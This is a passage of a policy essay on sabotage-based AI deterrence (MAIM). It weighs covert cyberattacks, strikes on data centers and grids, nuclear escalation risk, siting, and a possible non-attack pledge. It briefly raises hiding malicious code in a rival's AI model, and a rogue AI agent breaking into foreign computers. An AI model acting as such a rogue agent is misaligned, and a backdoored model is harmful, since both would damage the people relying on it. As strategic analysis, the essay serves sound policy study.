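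**Covert sabotage** of a training run also falls outside the American, Russian and North Korean conditions, since the loss is money and time. It is the easiest damage to deny, but it may not cause much delay. MIRI, a Berkeley nonprofit that wants to halt frontier AI development, observes in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that developers watch a model's performance closely during training and would probably notice tampering long before the run finished. The essay estimates that Stuxnet affected about 11 percent of vulnerable centrifuges. In two tabletop exercises it cites, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's AI projects, and both kept advancing, but more slowly. MIRI concedes that this is a small sample, and players may not act as governments would.

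A saboteur could do more damage to trust in an AI model than to hardware. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, suggests that China could hide malicious code in an American model, or merely claim that it had, and so make the Pentagon unwilling to rely on the model. A false claim would take almost no effort, but China could not then plausibly deny involvement.

Nuclear policy begins to matter with open cyberattacks. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney cite the 2018 Nuclear Posture Review and argue that China could risk nuclear war even by sabotaging an American project through a cyberattack. This is too strong for an attack that ruins the chips in one building. Such an attack would hardly count as a "significant" non-nuclear strategic attack under the 2018 review, which is no longer formally in force. The warning fits much better for an attack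 on a power plant or regional grid that serves a city as well as a data center.

Attackers would have a reason to target the grid, because large transformers can take years to replace and an AI campus is useless without power. A cyberattack on the grid would therefore be the most effective kind against AI, but also the most likely to be treated as an attack on the country. In China, it would also bring an attacker closer to the power stations and dams named in the missile force's 2004 textbook.

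Attacks with **missiles, drones or bombs** are hard to deny, and they delay a large country less than one might expect. The table below assumes that American AI compute grows as fast as the world's has recently, about 3.3-fold a year. For each share of compute lost, it gives the date when the national total was equal to what would remain.

| Share of American AI compute destroyed | The total falls back to its level of |
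|---|---|
| 5 percent (the largest campus) | About two weeks earlier |
| 17 percent (the five largest campuses) | About two months earlier |
| 45 percent | Six months earlier |
| 70 percent | A year earlier |

These figures understate the harm to a company that loses the campus running its most important training job, and a war would probably slow new construction. They also don't account for companies moving work between sites, which would reduce the harm. Even so, to delay American AI by half a year, an attacker would have to destroy about half the country's AI capacity, in dozens of places, and probably much of the power supply around it. The 2018 text covers a campaign like that, and the campaign would be a strong candidate for coverage under the current wording. Bombing the fabs in Taiwan would delay American AI much longer, but it would also cut off chips that China needs.

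China would also have trouble delivering a conventional strike. Delaney notes that China's long-range missiles, the DF-41 and DF-5B, do not seem to allow an attack that Washington would recognize as non-nuclear. American satellites would detect the launch within a minute or so, and the president would have to interpret it before any warhead landed. Drones hidden in trucks, like those Ukraine used against Russian air bases, would avoid this problem, but China would first have to smuggle them into the United States.

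The final category is **broader hostilities**. Delaney lists tactical nuclear strikes on AI infrastructure and a nuclear explosion high above the United States, whose electromagnetic pulse would wreck electronics across much of the country and set AI back by years. He thinks such steps are far less likely than cyberattacks. In these cases, the saboteur would be the first to use nuclear weapons. China would have to break its no-first-use pledge to do this, and no state's declared policy rules out a nuclear reply to a nuclear attack.

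### The same belief alarms both sides

Sabotage low on the escalation ladder carries little risk of nuclear retaliation but delays a rival's AI project only briefly. Longer delays require attacks that could meet the rival's declared conditions for nuclear use. A government would accept that danger only if it thought the rival's AI would be decisive, and the rival probably thinks so too.

The illustrative numbers used earlier for the defender's choice also apply to the attacker's. The loss of a large campus counts as 1 unit and a nuclear attack on one's cities as 1,000. Suppose sabotage has a 30 percent chance of stopping the rival, and ignore the damage from conventional retaliation. If falling behind would be a 50-unit loss for the attacker, sabotage is worth 15 units, and the attacker should hold back if it sees more than a 1.5 percent chance of a nuclear reply. If falling behind would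 be as bad as a nuclear attack, sabotage is worth 300 units, and the attacker could accept up to a 30 percent chance of a nuclear reply.

With the same numbers, the defender gains from nuclear retaliation only if it values the race at more than 725 units. So if both governments regard AI as just another industry, the attacker has little reason to strike and the defender has no reason to use nuclear weapons. If both believe, rightly or wrongly, that AI is a matter of survival, the attacker will tolerate a high risk of nuclear retaliation just when that risk is highest.

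In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Pimpale describes how AI might threaten a country's survival. He argues that by the mid-2030s AI could make research and production cheap enough for the leading country to track submarines, aim small warheads precisely and field some 100,000 interceptors in space (the United States now has 44 interceptors against long-range missiles). A country with these capabilities could destroy most of an enemy's nuclear weapons and shoot down the rest.

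A government that believed Pimpale would have a strong motive to sabotage its rival's data centers. It would also have time to respond in other ways, since he estimates that the leader would need two to five years to turn its AI lead into such a capability. The laggard could use that time to build more missiles, hide them better or negotiate, and it would almost certainly notice 100,000 interceptors going into orbit. Pimpale argues that the leader would improve its weapons faster than the laggard could adapt. He may be right, but the time available makes bombing data centers at the outset look premature.

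The defender also has a reason for restraint even when the stakes are high, because retaliation in kind can partly restore the earlier balance in AI. The United States could retaliate this way against China fairly easily, with bombers and cruise missiles. China would find it harder to reach American campuses with weapons that Washington would recognize as conventional, and might strike American bases in Asia instead.

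Delaney thinks Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage American AI, because it has no hope of competing. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, go further and say that a state with a weak AI program might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals or stealing their models. Because such a state has no large data centers to bomb, the United States would lack its most proportionate reply.

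### Limited, covert and announced attacks

Supporters of sabotage can try to avoid this problem by keeping the attack small. A night strike on one campus that killed a dozen people would probably stay well below the real American threshold, but it would set the national total back by only about two weeks. It could achieve more only if the attacker knew which site was running the decisive job and hit it before the developer copied the results elsewhere, which few intelligence services could count on.

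Covert action lowers the risk of retaliation while the victim is unsure who did it, or whether anyone did. But MAIM is meant to frighten rivals, and Hendrycks and Khoja say that early attacks can themselves signal to a rival that it has crossed a line. If the rival's engineers blame a bug for a corrupted training run, it won't get that signal. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat doesn't depend on attribution, because a developer that fears sabotage from anyone will be more cautious. That is plausible for the general fear of sabotage, but a government that wants a particular concession still has to let its rival know who is demanding it.

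An announced strike has the opposite strengths. Iran gave notice before it fired missiles at the American air base at Al Udeid in Qatar in June 2025. Nobody was killed, and President Trump thanked Tehran for the warning. Warning a data center's operators would let the staff leave, and warning the government would make a false alarm about a nuclear attack less likely. But the developer would also have time to move the files that make up its trained model, its most valuable possession, so the strike would destroy buildings and chips but not the AI. The defender would also have time to make a threat of its own, which would make it harder for both leaders to back down.

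So limits and secrecy do reduce the nuclear risk, but mostly by giving up the effect that was meant to justify taking it. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that MAIM can be useful even if it doesn't stop a determined rival, because it makes racing more expensive and steers the rival toward less dangerous methods. Sabotage by code may be enough for that, and the nuclear objection to it is weak. If a rival ignores every warning and hardens its data centers, they write, other states could "justifiably consider sober next steps". They don't name the steps, but only open attack is left on their escalation ladder.

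### Can sabotage deter at all?

Some critics doubt that the threat of sabotage would work even if nuclear weapons played no part. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, an early RAND commentary by Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), replies to *Superintelligence Strategy*. Its main objection, quoted by Hendrycks and Khoja, is that a state which halts its AI project under threat loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged, so it may as well continue and hope to avoid sabotage. The objection is a good one against threats to the project alone, but it leaves out the cost of rebuilding and the chance that the fighting spreads.

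MIRI reaches a related conclusion through a different argument. It lists seven conditions for deterrence, including a red line that can be monitored, a believable threat and a penalty larger than the gain. Sabotage can usually only delay a project, and delay is a small penalty to a state that expects to win permanent security. The threatening state would therefore also have to threaten punishment through attacks on targets other than AI. MIRI calls this far more dangerous, and nuclear doctrines support that view, because the American and Russian texts come closest to covering attacks on the wider economy or the grid. On this argument, MAIM can stay below nuclear thresholds only if it is too weak to deter.

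Wildeford and Delaney compare MAIM with mutual assured destruction, in which each side can destroy the other even after suffering a nuclear attack. Mutual assured destruction has a clear trigger, since a nuclear launch is hard to mistake for anything else and the victim can see who fired. Both sides also know that retaliation would get through. AI progress has no comparable trigger, because a developer can advance in small, hidden steps, none of which justifies an attack on its own.

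Hendrycks and Khoja respond that the comparison with mutual assured destruction is misplaced, because MAIM is a form of preemption and does not rely on retaliation. They compare it instead to the American effort to disable Iran's nuclear program. This answers much of the criticism but does not address how the target might retaliate. Iran has no nuclear weapons, and neither Iraq nor Syria had any when Israel bombed their reactors in 1981 and 2007. No state has made such an attack on the program of a rival that could retaliate with nuclear weapons.

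Their defense of vague red lines runs into the same difficulty. They note that American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure, and that no rival seems interested in finding out where the line is. This is thin evidence, since few states have had a motive to black out the United States in peacetime. But if vague nuclear threats do deter such attacks, they could also deter the sabotage that MAIM relies on. A Chinese leader who held back from attacking the American grid because of an unclear nuclear threat would presumably also hesitate to attack the power supply of American data centers.

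Delaney estimates the probability of each step in the argument. He gives a 70 percent chance that China will expect American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless, a 60 percent chance that it will then respond with sabotage that delays American AI by at least six months, and a 60 percent chance that the United States will then back down. The chance of all three is about 25 percent. These are one analyst's guesses, and he notes that the last two are linked, since China is less likely to attack if it expects the Americans to escalate. A six-month delay also looks hard to achieve without a large bombing campaign or lasting damage to the chip supply.

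A commenter on the LessWrong post *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* wrote that the paper it discusses presents the outcome it advocates as inevitable, in a way that seems intended to become a self-fulfilling prophecy. Military planners in Beijing and Washington read such papers, as the Chinese reaction to Stokes suggests. If each side comes to expect attacks on its data centers, it will defend them and prepare attacks of its own.

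RAND has since published an alternative, *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller 2026). It proposes that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter a rival's AI-enabled weapons, without trying to win the race or stop it. A government confident that it can survive losing the race has less reason to sabotage the leader, and developers that can recover quickly from sabotage have less reason to demand a drastic response. The strategy is weaker if superintelligence arrives suddenly and confers the power that Hendrycks and his co-authors expect, because the United States may then have no chance to recover.

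### Where to build

The easiest way to lower the nuclear risk is to put data centers where an attack would kill few people and hit nothing else important. Delaney recommends this to anyone who prefers MAIM to an American race for superintelligence. Northern Virginia has more than 300 data centers a short drive from the Pentagon and CIA headquarters, according to Defense.info. Most of them serve the internet and the cloud, and the biggest training campuses are elsewhere, but an attack on the Northern Virginia sites could easily look like an attack on the government.

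But a remote site can be near nuclear forces. Microsoft runs data centers in Cheyenne, Wyoming, beside the air base that commands one of the three American fields of land-based nuclear missiles. A ballistic missile heading for Cheyenne would look like the start of a disarming strike. OpenAI's first Stargate campus is in Abilene, Texas, close to an air base that the Air Force has chosen for its new nuclear-capable bomber. China is moving computing inland to regions such as Gansu and Inner Mongolia, where it has also built missile silos, though the data centers and silos may be hundreds of kilometers apart. The nuclear risk therefore depends more on a site's distance from radars, command posts and missile fields than on its distance from cities.

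A training campus in the Gulf is further from American nuclear forces than one in Wyoming, but Iran has already shown that it is easier to hit. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) treats the location of frontier AI data centers as a strategic choice and examines which assets and workloads belong in which countries.

Remote siting makes attacks more tempting, since a planner can promise a president that almost nobody will die. Delaney accepts this in exchange for a less deadly form of sabotage. He also advises MAIM's supporters against the strictest cybersecurity for AI projects, so that rivals can see what is happening and have no need to bomb them. Companies are unlikely to leave their networks open to Chinese hackers for the sake of strategic stability, and those who want the United States to win the AI race advise hardening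 the sites and promising severe retaliation instead. That promise would have to exclude nuclear weapons to avoid adding to the danger.

### Red lines and a pledge not to attack

Hendrycks prefers to draw the red line at thousands of AIs doing AI research entirely on their own. He expects that such a program would take months to produce superintelligence and that spies could detect it. MIRI thinks this is far too late, and would draw the line at chip production or at the concentration of computing power in data centers, both of which outsiders can monitor. The earlier line has a mixed effect on nuclear risk. The defender would have less at stake when attacked, so a nuclear reply would be less likely. But the attacker would be bombing ordinary industry because of what that industry might later become, and would probably have to do so more often.

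Governments could also agree not to attack certain targets. If both sides spared regional power grids and any network used for nuclear warning and command, the worst outcomes would become much less likely, even if data centers were attacked. But each side would have to give the other some idea of where those networks run, which neither would do willingly.

A pledge not to attack AI infrastructure at all would go further, and there is a precedent. On December 31, 1988, India and Pakistan agreed not to destroy or damage each other's nuclear installations, directly or indirectly, or to help others do so. The agreement, which came into force in 1991, protects enrichment and reprocessing plants whether they serve weapons or power stations. Every January since 1992, even after the Kargil war of 1999, the two governments have exchanged lists of the sites it covers, with their latitude and longitude.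 A similar rule would suit data centers, because many have both civilian and military customers.

The precedent is also encouraging because the agreement is very short and has no inspectors. When the two sides first exchanged lists, each reportedly suspected the other of leaving out an enrichment plant, but they continued with the agreement anyway. Large data centers would be harder to conceal than enrichment plants, since satellites can already find them. A list could include every site above a certain power capacity.

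But India and Pakistan had a reason to make this agreement that the United States and China lack. A bombed reactor could spread radioactive material over both countries, while a burning data center harms mainly its owner. Also, neither government thought its neighbor's reactors were about to produce a weapon that would end the rivalry for good. A pledge not to attack data centers would be hardest to keep if one side believed its rival's data centers were about to produce such a weapon. The pledge would be most useful before then, when it could help prevent attacks in an ordinary crisis and discourage countries from copying what Russia and Ukraine did in 2026.

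A pledge would also conflict with MAIM, which depends on data centers remaining open to attack. If Washington and Beijing gave up the right to sabotage each other's projects, Hendrycks and his co-authors would want inspections or limits on automated AI research instead. A narrower pledge covering only physical attacks would be easier to reconcile with their plan. It would rule out the attacks most likely to lead to war but still allow spying and hacking.

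### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Nothing of this kind is on the public agenda. In September 2026 the two governments set up a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits" of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes from both governments' statements. Neither statement mentions attacks on data centers, sabotage or red lines for AI development. The next round of the dialogue was due in November.

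At earlier talks in Switzerland in 2024, the American delegation wanted to discuss the loss of control over advanced AI, but the Chinese side treated this as almost theoretical and turned to export controls, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). Jake Sullivan, then the national security adviser, said Chinese officials naturally regard any American proposal to limit a capability as a trap. Talk in Washington of bombing Chinese data centers must have strengthened that suspicion, and it also gives Beijing a reason to ask for a pledge.

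The incident channel is meant mainly for accidents. Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expected it to cover events such as an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country, or an unintended cyberattack shutting down a hospital. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution would also include deliberate attacks that use AI, and said anything affecting nuclear command should reach both leaders quickly. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought September's limited results might be close to the most that relations now allow.

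Even a channel for accidents could help after a suspicious failure at a large data center. If a rogue agent had caused the failure, the country it came from could say so before the other side concluded it was sabotage. A government that had sabotaged the site would deny it over the same channel, so the channel will be most useful if both sides have already used it honestly for smaller incidents.
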